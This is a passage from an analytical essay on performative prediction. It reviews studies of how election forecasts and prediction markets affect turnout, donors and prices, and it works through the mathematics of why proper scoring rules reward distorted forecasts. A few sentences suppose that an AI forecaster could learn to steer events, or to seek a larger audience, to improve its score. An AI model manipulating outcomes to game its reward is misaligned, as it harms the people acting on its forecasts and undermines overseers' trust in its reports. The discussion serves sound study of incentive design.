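*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested this on 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Respondents read about an invented US Senate race in which candidate A shared most of their views and was better qualified. Each saw a randomly assigned projection of A's expected vote share (45% to 55%), A's chance of winning (13% to 87%), or both. The two scales matched, so a 55% share corresponded to an 87% chance. Respondents then estimated both numbers themselves.

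| What respondents saw | Vote share they expected for A | Chance of winning they gave A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% chance expected A to win by 29 points, although the equivalent projection was a 10-point lead. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw a probability were also on average 7 points more certain who would win than people who saw a vote share. Part of the problem was that people confused the two measures. Across the whole experiment, 38% of respondents gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning.

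Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen independently found the same pattern. In one of their studies, during the 2016 presidential campaign, people who saw Hillary Clinton's forecast chance of winning expected her to get 60.5% of the vote, while her forecast vote share was 52.6%.

Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the Senate experiment contradicted the paper's own argument, because it showed that people are underconfident when they see a probability. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who reviewed the dispute, couldn't see what Silver was referring to, but the table's last column supports Silver, since people who read 87% answered 70%. Matt Grossmann, another participant in the dispute, suggested that people may lower the probability in their heads but still picture a landslide, and that this picture may be what keeps them at home. Silver answered, correctly,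 that nobody had tested this. The experiment shows that people who see a probability underestimate the chance of winning and overestimate the margin, but it doesn't show which of these beliefs they act on.

### From belief to behaviour

Political scientists often describe the decision to vote with a formula that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968. A person votes if

P × B + D > C,

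where P is the perceived probability of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost of voting. A forecast that makes the race look settled lowers P. People with a strong sense of duty vote anyway, so the forecast should matter only to those for whom the two sides of the formula are nearly equal.

In the Senate experiment, about 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever projection they saw. Westwood and colleagues therefore designed a game in which voting cost money. In each of five rounds, 1,171 players joined one of two teams. A player could pay $1 to vote, which supposedly raised the team's chance of winning. Players then gained $2 if their team won or lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's projected vote share and its probability of winning. They believed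 these figures came from a poll of the other players, but the researchers had drawn them at random.

The further the probability was from 50%, the fewer players voted. A probability 20 points from 50% reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points away reduced it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2).

The projected vote share had no detectable effect, and the researchers took this as a sign that probabilities discourage voters more. But the two estimates were similar. For each point away from 50%, voting fell by an estimated 0.17 points with the probability and 0.13 with the vote share. The vote-share estimate was far less precise, and the vote shares in the game ranged only from 40% to 60%. Probabilities may discourage voters mainly because they cover a wider range, so that a lead of a few points in the polls becomes a probability of 80% or 90%.

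Players didn't follow the formula closely. Winning was worth $4 more than losing, so a $1 vote paid for itself only if it had at least a 25% chance of deciding the round. Yet when the researchers told players their group had about 32 or about 512 members, the size didn't detectably change the effect of the probability. Players seem to have based their decisions roughly on whether either side could still win.

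Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that players in the game whose team was far ahead reacted differently from players whose team was far behind. This matters more for the response function than the size of the drop. If supporters of both candidates stay home at the same rate, turnout falls but the same candidate wins, and f is flat. A forecast can change the winner through turnout only if one side sees it more often or reacts to it more strongly.

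Westwood and colleagues argue that this may have happened in 2016. The websites that published probability forecasts had left-leaning audiences, and in the Senate experiment a probability raised people's certainty most when their own candidate was ahead. Forecasters gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. She lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, and an effect much smaller than the one in the game could have reversed these margins. But nobody measured how many Democrats in those states stayed home because of a forecast.

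The best survey evidence is only a correlation. In the American National Election Studies, a survey series that began in the mid-twentieth century, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. In 2016, more than 30% of Democrats expected Clinton to win comfortably. The correlation remains after accounting for whether people had voted before, but some people may have first decided not to vote and then told themselves that their vote would make no difference.

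Urminsky disputes the conclusion about turnout but not the one about beliefs. He and Shen asked 854 participants across four studies whether they intended to vote, and found no significant effect of the forecast's format. Westwood and colleagues reply that stated intentions cannot show such an effect, because saying that one will vote takes no effort, and when nearly everybody says it there is almost no variation to explain. This is a good reason to discount the null result, but it doesn't make a game played for a dollar evidence about a real election. Gelman thought the null result was too noisy to be strong evidence, was generally sceptical that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, and concluded that he did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

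Urminsky also pointed out that probabilities mislead people least in close races, where a few abstentions could matter, and most in lopsided races, where it would take an enormous number of abstentions to change the winner. That holds if the forecast is right about how close the race is. In 2016 several forecasts gave Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning a race that turned out to be very close. A mistake of that kind can discourage people from voting when a few votes could change the result.

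### Turnout in real elections

The largest effect in a real election comes from France, where some overseas territories voted after exit polls had come out. Rebecca Morton and colleagues used a change in the voting arrangements to estimate that this lowered turnout by 12 percentage points (cited in Westwood and colleagues). An exit poll taken after most people have voted is almost an announcement of the winner, so this is probably close to the largest effect that information alone can have. In the United States, television networks have sometimes named the winner of a presidential election while people on the West Coast were still voting. Researchers generally found small effects on turnout there, though many people had already voted by then.

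Experiments in which researchers told voters that a race was close found much smaller effects. *When Predictions Become News*, an essay on betting markets and elections, describes a study by Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler of a race for the Massachusetts legislature that ended in an exact tie. Before the rerun, they told a random group of voters that a single vote could have decided the previous election. Even this strong message barely changed turnout. In large field experiments, Alan Gerber and colleagues showed voters different poll results, which changed their beliefs about how close the race was but barely changed turnout. A study of Swiss referendums found a somewhat larger effect, with heavily publicised close polls raising turnout by a few percentage points.

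The essay concludes that such effects are usually small, and adds that American elections would be far more erratic if voters reacted strongly to news about who is ahead. It also discloses its author's consulting income from an investor in Kalshi, a large prediction market, though both American studies are older than that investment.

Westwood and colleagues interpret the field experiments differently. Some researchers sent their messages on postcards, which voters may throw away unread, and a study that delivered polls by telephone did raise turnout among the people it reached. But unread postcards can't fully explain the results, because Gerber's voters did change their beliefs, though they don't seem to have changed their behaviour. All these experiments also tested the effect of news that a race was close. A forecast that a race is settled might have a stronger effect, as it did in France.

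For *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues ran a website that forecast the elections for governor during the 2022 US midterms, and recruited 1,327 people from 15 states to take part in a study of it. Each participant who went on to the website saw the forecast in one of four graphic displays, and some displays led to a stronger intention to vote than others. For example, people who saw two shaded intervals, one for each candidate, rated their intention 0.78 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who saw a single plot made of dots, based on the same forecast. Because all the participants saw a forecast before they answered, the study can't show how publishing a forecast compares with publishing none. The participants were also unusually engaged in politics. In the final wave, 77% said they had voted, compared with a turnout of 46% in the general population.

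In 100 of 1,059 responses before the election, participants mentioned that seeing their own candidate ahead might discourage voting, and in 74 they mentioned that it might encourage it. For a candidate who was behind, they mentioned discouragement in 61 responses and encouragement in 92. Taken at face value, this suggests that forecasts are slightly self-defeating, with opposite reactions partly cancelling out. But people are poor judges of how forecasts affect voting. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, few people thought that forecasts affected their own vote, while 63% thought that forecasts affected other people's.

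### Changing sides

A forecast could also change which side people support. In an experiment on a diverse national sample, David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra gave people different figures for three public policies. Some saw a poll showing how many people supported the policy, and others saw a probability that it would pass. The probabilities had no detectable effect on people's own attitudes. Polls showing low support made people less favourable to a policy, but polls showing high support did not make them more favourable.

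This fits the idea that people follow the opinions of others. A poll measures those opinions, while a probability also depends on legislators, procedure and luck. If the result also holds for candidates, a published probability produces little bandwagon effect. But primary voters often want a candidate who can beat the other party, so they have a reason to care about the probability itself.

In October 2026, Lee (2026), in *New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters*, reported a survey, supported by the Brennan Center for Justice, in which market odds changed voters' views of which candidates were electable. Yoon (2026), in *Will Prediction Markets Affect Democracy?*, notes that this happened even though the voters were deeply sceptical of prediction markets, and warns that market odds can dissuade people from voting. The change in voters' views does not establish that anybody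 stayed at home or switched candidates.

Few people follow these markets directly. FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* reports that 3% of Americans had used Kalshi in the previous six months. In a survey covered by Scripps News in *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading*, 57% said they were not very or not at all familiar with prediction markets. Television reaches far more people. Sataua (2026), in *Most Americans oppose election betting*, describes networks adding market prices to their coverage of the 2026 midterms, and Yoon lists agreements that the two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, have made with companies including CNN, CNBC, Fox and Dow Jones. The amount of betting is a poor measure of this exposure, because the odds may well have reached more viewers in 2026 than in 2024 even though traders staked $2.7 billion on the 2026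 elections, compared with $8.5 billion on those of 2024 (Radde 2026, *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*).

When a strong favourite loses, it is hard to tell whether the forecast made supporters complacent or was simply wrong. *Prediction markets’ reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that both markets made Francesca Hong the overwhelming favourite in the Democratic primary for governor, which she lost. The polls were also badly wrong (Fortune, 2026), so traders may have copied the pollsters' mistake. But complacency could also explain the polling error, because a poll taken before election day would still count supporters who later decided not to vote. A few famous upsets don't show much either, because a candidate with a correct 85% forecast loses about one time in seven even if the forecast has no influence.

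Forecasts can also affect whether people accept a result. During the count in the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary, online influencers accused officials of cheating the Republican Spencer Pratt out of a place in the runoff, and pointed to market odds that had favoured him to finish second. In a survey of likely voters described in Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting*, more than a third said they would have less confidence in an election if the outcome differed from the market odds. This reaction comes after the vote, so it leaves f unchanged for the question "Will Pratt reach the runoff?", but the earlier odds could greatly affect the answer to "Will the losing side accept the result?"

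### The election-night error of 2018

On the night of the 2018 midterms, FiveThirtyEight updated its forecast for the House of Representatives as votes came in. At about 8:15 p.m. the published chance of a Republican majority jumped to 60%, because the model's estimates from partial counts were biased. Republican odds on PredictIt, a small prediction market, then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. FiveThirtyEight soon changed the model to wait for projected winners, and the Republicans lost the House.

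Westwood and colleagues treat this as evidence that traders still relied on such forecasts after 2016. A forecasting error helps researchers isolate the effect of a forecast, because an ordinary change in a forecast usually reflects real news that would have moved traders anyway. Financial experts expected a Republican House to mean more spending, lower taxes and higher inflation, which would explain the rise in yields. The researchers also thought chance was an unlikely explanation, because the only bond market open at the time was in Britain, where it was 1 a.m., and little else was happening in the United States.

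It is hard to tell from this accident how much the forecast itself moved traders, because they could see the same partial counts that misled the model, and some may have made the same mistake without looking at FiveThirtyEight. If the forecast did move them, it had a large effect on prices that evening but almost none on the election result it was predicting, since voting had already ended in much of the country.

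### Donors, journalists and officials

A few influential people who react to a forecast may affect the outcome more than thousands of voters who do. James Comey, then director of the FBI, later said he felt obliged to tell Congress about the reopened investigation into Clinton's emails because he was certain she would win. The Obama administration's response to Russian interference was muted, reportedly in part because officials were also confident of her victory. Polls and forecasts presumably contributed to this confidence in both cases, but nobody can say how much.

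Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that prediction markets affect outcomes mainly through people such as donors. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate but keep giving money because none of them knows what the others think. A public price gives them a common reference point. If it falls, each donor knows that the others have seen it fall, and they may all stop giving at the same time. Nechepurenko defines the strength of this effect as the rate at which the outcome changes with the price, which is the slope of f when the outcome is a probability.

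The argument is a plausible hypothesis, but the data behind it do not measure that slope. The data are other researchers' records of trading and accuracy, press reports, and counts of media citations, used as a stand-in for influence. Nechepurenko combines some of the trading data into an index of how credible a price movement is. The index is high when the movement lasts, most of the trading goes in one direction, and the trading is spread over many people. On Polymarket's contract for a Trump victory in 2024, the price jumped 11 cents after the June debate between Biden and Trump, but only 2 cents of the rise were left four hours later. The price also jumped 11 cents after the attempt on Trump's life in July, and it stayed there. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt, so Nechepurenko predicts that the second jump had a stronger effect on donors and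 journalists. The paper contains no records of donations or endorsements to check this against. Part of the index is also guesswork, because Nechepurenko had no figures for how concentrated the trading was and assumed a moderate level for every event.

Nechepurenko's main political example is Biden's withdrawal from the race. The market's probability that he would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day. Donors and party leaders had watched the same debate, so it could have caused both their alarm and the price rise. Nechepurenko accepts this and calls the size of any effect from the price an open question. Nechepurenko also treats the episode as a weak signal because the jump after the debate mostly reversed, but that reversal was in the contract on Trump's victory, not the one on Biden's withdrawal. The claim that elites react much more than voters rests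 partly on Rothschild and Malhotra, who studied the general public.

The paper's strongest evidence is supposed to come from finance. After a high inflation figure in April 2024, the market-implied probability that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in June fell from about 50% to 19.4% in a day, and traders and firms revised their plans. But they would have done so because of the inflation figure even if nobody had published a probability. The bond traders of 2018 are a better case, because the trigger for that movement was at least partly a mistake.

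### How steep the curve could be

A hypothetical race shows what these results could mean for f. Two candidates have equal support, 60% of each side's supporters would normally vote, and the expected vote share has a standard error of 2 points, so each candidate has a 50% chance of winning. A forecaster then publishes a 90% chance for one of them. The table gives that candidate's real chance under four assumed reactions to the forecast, along with the average slope of f between forecasts of 50% and 90%.

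| Assumed reaction to the 90% forecast | Favourite's expected vote share | Favourite's chance of winning | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout falls 6.9 points on both sides | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Turnout falls 6.9 points among the favourite's supporters only | 46.9% | 6% | −1.1 |
| Turnout falls 0.69 points among the favourite's supporters only | 49.7% | 44% | −0.14 |
| One voter in 200 switches to the favourite | 50.5% | 60% | +0.25 |

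The slope of −1.1 assumes that every voter sees the forecast, that real voters react as strongly as the players did in the voting game, and that only one side reacts. The field experiments make the second assumption doubtful, and the game doesn't support the third. A difference between the two sides' reactions one tenth as large is more plausible, and gives a slope of −0.14. No study here found that seeing a probability made one voter in 200 switch, but such a small shift would be very hard to detect, so a slope of +0.25 can't be ruled out either. For a close race with heavy coverage, a slope between about −0.15 and +0.25 therefore seems plausible, and the evidence doesn't show whether it is positive or negative. With a slope this small, an election has exactly one correct forecast, unlike the newspaper's bank.

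A fall in turnout changes the chance of winning much less in a lopsided race. If the favourite expects 56% of the vote, the same 0.69-point fall in turnout among the favourite's supporters lowers the chance of winning only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

These slopes describe what happens when all the forecasts that voters see move together. A single website among many has less influence, unless other forecasters copy it. The estimates also leave out donors and officials, whose reactions could make the curve steeper, or make it jump if one official acts only when the forecast is above a fixed level. The estimates are of little use for banks, because depositors have far more reason than voters to act on a forecast. A depositor who wrongly assumes that a bank is safe can lose a great deal by waiting, while a voter who wrongly assumes that a race is settled loses almost nothing personally.

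## Why ordinary scoring rules reward wrong forecasts

Contest organisers rank forecasters by their scores, and some clients pay them based on those scores. Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster cannot affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper, and most later work has relied on it, according to Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

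A forecaster who can affect the event has two ways to improve a score. One is to predict more accurately, and the other is to make the event easier to predict. The expected Brier penalty has the same two terms as for an event that nobody can influence, with f(p) in place of the fixed chance q:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The squared term measures inaccuracy, and the other term measures how unpredictable the event is, from zero for a certainty to 0.25 for a coin toss. If the slope of f is not zero, changing the report changes both terms.

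Forecasters have the most influence over an outcome when it is their own behaviour. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues) studies crowdsourcing workers who forecast what they themselves will do. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 60% chance that she will turn up tomorrow. Reporting 60% has an expected penalty of 0.24. If she reports 100% and then makes sure to turn up, the penalty is zero. Her forecast is accurate, but she has changed her plans to match it. A forecaster who can influence an event only through an audience has less control, and the report with the best expected score is then usually inaccurate.

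### The best report on a straight line

Any straight response function with a slope other than 1 can be written as

f(p) = p* + a(p − p*),

where p* is the fixed point and a is the slope. For the nervous bank, p* was 20% and a was 0.5.

The forecaster's stake in the event is the difference between the two possible penalties, p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1. If the forecaster reports 90%, the penalty is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so the stake is 0.80. At 50%, the stake is zero.

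Now suppose the forecaster raises the report by a tiny amount d. The event becomes likelier by a × d, which lowers the expected penalty by a(2p − 1)d. But if the report is already above the true probability, raising it also makes it less accurate, which adds 2(p − f(p))d. The best report is where these two effects balance:

p − f(p) = a(p − 0.5).

The left side is the error in the published forecast. It is zero only if the slope is zero or the report is 50%. Solving for p gives

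p = p* + a(p* − 0.5)/(1 − 2a).

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) derives the same formula for a model that also penalizes failing an audit; the penalty terms drop out here. The formula holds for slopes below 0.5. If it gives more than 100% or less than 0%, the best report is 100% or 0%, respectively. For slopes above 0.5, the best report is always 0% or 100%, because the gain in predictability grows faster than the loss in accuracy.

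This report is called the score-maximising report, or in the research literature the performatively optimal one. Three examples show how far it can be from the truth:

| Fixed point | Slope | Score-maximising report | True chance after that report | Expected penalty | Expected penalty at the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | 90% | 82% | 0.154 | 0.160 |
| 80% | −0.2 | 75.7% | 80.9% | 0.157 | 0.160 |
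| 70% | 0.6 | 100% | 88% | 0.120 | 0.210 |

In the first example, a forecaster who moves from the correct 80% to 81% adds only 0.00006 to the expected penalty through inaccuracy, but subtracts 0.0012 by making the event more predictable. The penalty for inaccuracy grows faster with each further increase, and above 90% the total expected penalty starts to rise. A report of 100% has an expected penalty of 0.160, the same as the correct forecast.

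When the influence is self-defeating, the forecaster gains by understating the probability. In the second example, a lower report makes the event slightly more likely, and so slightly easier to predict. In the third example, the influence is so strong that the forecaster scores best by reporting a probability of 100%, even though the event doesn't happen about one time in eight.

The balance condition also holds for curves if we replace a with the curve's slope at the published forecast. Chan considers a response function in which confident forecasts push the true probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the candidate would have an 80% chance without this effect, the curve is f(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − 0.5)². The correct public forecast is about 73%, but the score-maximising report is 68%, which leaves the candidate with a 76% chance.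 Chan counts any report other than the original 80% as manipulation. That seems the wrong standard for a public forecast, because publishing 80% would lower the chance to 69%.

### Beyond the Brier score

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has the same problem. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters who can't influence the outcome get their best expected score only by reporting honestly. For any probability strictly between 0% and 100%, they constructed a response function that makes that probability the only correct forecast, even though a different forecast scores better.

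The proof starts from the line f(p) = p, as in Bob's leap across the chasm, where every forecast is correct but some score better than others. Tilting the line slightly leaves only one correct forecast. With f(p) = 0.5 + 0.9(p − 0.5), that forecast is 50%, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.25. But a forecast of 100% produces a 95% chance and an expected penalty of only 0.05.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that such cases are typical. A fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% can be the best report only if, at that point, the curve is flat or the forecaster has no stake. Under the Brier score, the stake is zero only at 50%. A smooth curve drawn at random has zero probability of crossing the diagonal exactly where one of these conditions holds.

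The theorem assumes that the scoring rule and the curve are smooth, and that the random draw does not favour any exact combination of height and slope. It does not cover honest reports of 0% or 100%, or questions on which forecasts have no influence, because their curves are exactly flat. It shows only that the best report is almost never exactly right, and the error could be a thousandth of a point.

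Oesterheld and colleagues derived an upper bound on the size of the error. At a score-maximising report strictly between 0% and 100%, the error equals the slope of f multiplied by the forecaster's stake, divided by how sharply the rule penalises small inaccuracies. Under the Brier score, the stake is at most 1 and the sharpness is always 2, so the error is at most half the steepest slope of f.

The logarithmic score does better. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier version of the work by the same researchers, shows that the forecast's error under this score is at most about 0.22 times the steepest slope. With a slope of 0.25, the limits are 12.5 percentage points for the Brier score and about 5.5 for the logarithmic score.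 In the first example in the table, the logarithmic score would lead the forecaster to publish about 85.5% when the truth is 81.1%, half the error that the Brier score produces. The researchers' calculations with straight lines show that some forecasters reach these limits when the slope is 0.5 or less.

A forecast can be nearly accurate and still be far from the only correct forecast. Suppose the chance that a vaccination campaign succeeds rises with the published forecast at a slope of 0.97 until both reach 80%, then stays at 80%. The only correct forecast is 80%, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.16. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the chance of success falls to 2.4%, and the expected penalty falls to 0.024. Anyone checking the forecaster's record would find an error of only 2.4 points, but the forecast would have ruined a campaign that would probably have succeeded if the forecaster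 had published 80%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that as the slope approaches 1, the distance between the forecast with the best expected score and the correct forecast can come arbitrarily close to 100 points, whatever strictly proper rule is used.

### Changing the scoring rule

For questions with two outcomes, a designer can shrink the error by using a rule that punishes small inaccuracies more sharply relative to the stake it gives the forecaster. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential scoring rule in which the sharpness is always K times the stake, so the error is at most the steepest slope divided by K. If the slope is at most 0.2, setting K to 20 keeps the error within one percentage point.

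But under this rule, the penalty for misreporting depends heavily on the true probability. With K at 20, misreporting by a given amount costs e¹⁶ (almost nine million) times as much when the true probability is 90% as when it is 10%. If a small mistake at 10% costs the forecaster one cent, the same mistake at 90% costs about $89,000. No client would agree to those terms, and a forecaster paid this way would have little reason to work on questions with low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues add that an AI model trained with such a rule might predict much worse in some parts of the range than in others.

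Any proper rule with the same guarantee provably must have stakes that grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks or the permitted slope increases. This is true even for probabilities between 25% and 75%, so near-certain forecasts don't explain the growth.

With three or more outcomes, even unequal stakes are not enough to prevent wrong forecasts. For any limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the outcome, there is some level of error that no proper scoring rule can prevent. When there are only two outcomes, a forecast can only move up or down, and the designer can make the rule steeper in one direction. A third outcome lets the forecast also move along a path on which all honest forecasts score equally well. For any scoring rule, there is a response function under which moving along such a path makes the event easier to predict and so improves the forecaster's score.

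The theorem proves only that a small error is unavoidable. When influence is weak, the proven minimum is roughly 1.3% of the slope, although the real minimum may be higher. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect rule, but one that works well in practice may still be possible.

Typical errors under the Brier score are much larger, at least when influence is strong. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using 1,000 randomly generated linear response functions. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948. They measured error as Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast and the true probabilities. A forecast that is 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another has an error of about 0.10.

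The mean error was 0.100, the median was 0.076, and a quarter of the runs had errors above 0.138. The score-maximising report was on average 0.152 from the fixed point. Errors were larger when influence was stronger, but they depended even more on where the fixed point was. If the correct forecast gave all five outcomes similar probabilities, the forecaster had little incentive to favour any of them, and its report was more accurate.

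These figures are averages over simulated worlds in which the forecast strongly influenced the outcome. The results imply an average maximum slope of about 0.56, more than twice the largest slope that seems plausible for an election.

Asking for conditional forecasts does not remove the incentive either. Climate scientists, for example, forecast temperatures separately for each path that emissions might take. Their forecasts may affect which path governments choose, but not the temperature that follows from a given path, so correct conditional forecasts exist. But a forecaster can still gain by steering people towards the path that is easier to predict.

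*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken et al., 2026) gives an example that can be put in terms of two policies. An event has a 50% chance under policy A and a 25% chance under policy B. If the forecaster publishes these correct figures, the government chooses A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster publishes 40% for both, the government chooses B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.21. The second forecast scores better even though it is wrong about both policies, including the one the government adopts, where everyone can check the outcome. The paper proves that this can happen under any ordinary scoring rule that gives correct forecasts of some events better expected scores than correct forecasts of others, unless something restricts how people react to the forecasts.

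### Why extreme forecasts score better

Among the newspaper's three correct forecasts of a bank run, the Brier score favours 10% and 90% equally over 60%.

Every strictly proper rule creates a similar preference. Under the Brier score, for example, a newspaper that publishes 60% has a penalty of 0.16 if the run happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so it would prefer a run. If the true chance rose from 60% to 90% and the newspaper still published 60%, its expected penalty would fall from 0.24 to 0.18, because the outcome it prefers would be more likely. Correcting the forecast to 90% would lower the expected penalty again, to 0.09, so an accurate forecast of 90% scores better than an accurate forecast of 60%.

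The same reasoning applies to any fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% under any strictly proper rule. Every higher fixed point scores better, or every lower one does, or both. With more than two outcomes, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points cannot score best.

Details of the scoring rule that look harmless can determine which extreme forecast scores best. Suppose the newspaper's owner awards a one-point bonus if the run happens and subtracts the Brier penalty whether or not it does. For a forecaster without influence, this rule is just as proper as the Brier score, because no report can change the chance of receiving the bonus. But the newspaper's expected score is now 0.01 at 10%, 0.36 at 60% and 0.81 at 90%. The forecasts of 10% and 90% no longer tie, and the newspaper has a strong reason to bring about a run. A bonus for the bank's survival would instead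 give it a strong reason to prevent one.

The plain Brier score also gives the newspaper a reason to prefer one forecast over another if it is willing to publish one that is slightly wrong. If it publishes 100%, the chance of a run is 94.6% and the expected penalty is only 0.054. The best low forecast, about 3%, has an expected penalty of 0.078. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore announce that the run was certain. Compared with honestly publishing 10%, this would improve its expected score by 0.036 and raise the chance of a run by almost 85 percentage points.

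That result depends on the exact shape of an invented curve, and a small change could make the low end better. In either case, the calculation doesn't include the depositors' interests. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, worries more about the choice among self-consistent answers than about the forecast's influence on events, because an AI forecaster could learn to use its rule for choosing to steer events.

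### Whether real influence is strong enough to matter

Even if the mathematics is correct, public forecasts may rarely move events by much. For a close, heavily covered election, the evidence suggests a slope between about −0.15 and +0.25, and most questions on forecasting sites attract far less attention. Nechepurenko also regards self-fulfilling effects as more moderate in politics. The table shows what slopes of this size would do under the Brier score if the correct forecast were 80%.

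| Slope | Score-maximising report | True chance | Improvement in expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 76.7% | 80.5% | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.00001 |
| 0.05 | 81.7% | 80.1% | 0.00025 |
| 0.25 | 95% | 83.8% | 0.011 |

When a forecast has little influence on the outcome, the forecaster gains very little by misreporting. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to the slope, but the reward for misreporting shrinks with the square of the slope, so a tenth of the influence gives roughly a hundredth of the reward. With a slope of 0.05, a forecaster could hardly discover the reward by experience. An honest forecast of 80% has a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so detecting an average improvement of 0.00025 would take on the order of a million questions. A forecaster who contributes one of a hundred forecasts to a published average has only about a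 hundredth of the average's influence, and even less to gain.

To gain from misreporting, the forecaster also has to know whether the forecast makes the outcome more or less likely. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows f, but point out that an unsure forecaster can use the average of the possible curves. If the slope is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1 around the same fixed point, the average curve is flat and honest reporting is best. For elections, the evidence doesn't show whether the slope is positive or negative, and this uncertainty protects against deliberate exaggeration better than any scoring rule does.

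Training on past events gives similar protection. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes language models trained on questions about politics, economics, sport and other news, with five proper scoring rules as their reward. The events had already happened, so no forecast made during training could change them, and the training could not directly reward influence. It could do so if developers trained a model on live questions and published its forecasts before the events.

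Weak influence can still matter when the correct probability is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance of failing, and each percentage point added to the published forecast raises that chance by only 0.02 points. The forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 0%. The error is just under one percentage point, but a town told there is no risk may not prepare an evacuation. If each added point raised the chance by 0.1 points instead, the forecaster would do best to report even a 5% risk as zero. The logarithmic score prevents forecasts of zero here, because a report of 0% carries an infinite penalty if the dam fails. In the 5% case, it would still lead the forecaster to publish about 3.7%, when the true risk is 4.9%.

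Bank depositors may also react far more strongly than voters. Influence may add up over many forecasts, too. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* raises this possibility for an AI system that answers many questions, though the paper's calculations cover only one forecast at a time. Finally, the forecaster may be able to increase the slope. On the line with a fixed point of 80%, doubling the slope from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the reward for misreporting from about 0.001 to 0.006, so a forecaster that has learned to use its influence to increase its reward also has a reason to look for a larger audience.

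## Payment and training rules that restore honest forecasts

A forecaster who exaggerates to make an event more predictable gains only because the score counts the forecast's effect on the event. On the line with a fixed point of 80% and a slope of 0.2, the score-maximising report is 90%, which produces an 82% chance. If the chance then stayed at 82% and the forecaster could choose again, 82% would score better than 90%. Only at a fixed point would the forecaster have no reason to change the report. The methods below leave the forecast public and influential but, in different ways, score each report as if it could not change the outcome.

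Oesterheld and colleagues model this as a game. The forecaster chooses p, and a second player chooses q and does best by setting q = f(p). The forecaster is scored on how well p predicts an event with probability q. If both choose at the same time, the game is in equilibrium only when p = q = f(p), so the forecast is a fixed point. If the forecaster chooses first, it can anticipate the second player's response, and it again does best by reporting whatever p maximises its score given that response.

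### Retraining on the last forecast's results

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this distinction into machine learning. In their main example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Their performatively optimal model is the counterpart of the score-maximising report. They call a model performatively stable if no other model would better predict the data that results from using that model. When the model is a single probability and the loss is a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

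Companies often look for stable models without knowing it. They put a model to use, collect the data that result, fit a new model to those data, and repeat. Under the Brier score, the forecast that best fits events with a frequency of f(p) is f(p) itself, so each round publishes the chance that the previous forecast produced. Starting from the exaggerated 90%, retraining gives these results:

| Round | Published forecast | Resulting chance | Expected Brier penalty |
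|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 0.1540 |
| 2 | 82% | 80.4% | 0.1578 |
| 3 | 80.4% | 80.08% | 0.1595 |
| 4 | 80.08% | 80.016% | 0.1599 |

After each round, the distance to 80% is one fifth of what it was. The expected penalty rises as the forecast becomes more accurate, because the event becomes harder to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ is the least curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change. Under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. For a single probability, this is the condition in Banach's theorem, that the slope of f stays between −1 and 1.

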